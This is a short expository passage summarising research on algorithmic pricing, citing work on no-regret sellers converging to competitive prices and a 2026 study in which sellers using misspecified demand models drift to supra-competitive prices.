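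Research on algorithmic pricing broadly agrees with the auction results. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes a 2025 result that sellers using mean-based no-regret algorithms converge to competitive prices, although there are two-player equilibria with high prices in which one seller uses a no-regret strategy. It also cites a 2010 theorem by Uri Nadav and Georgios Piliouras that prices under no-regret play approach the competitive level as the number of sellers grows, much as an auction's guaranteed revenue rises with the number of bidders.

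Other simple algorithms can still lead to high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who repeatedly estimate demand from their data with an incorrect model, then charge the price that looks best. The sellers experiment independently and never threaten or punish one another, but their prices become correlated as they learn, which raises prices above the competitive level.
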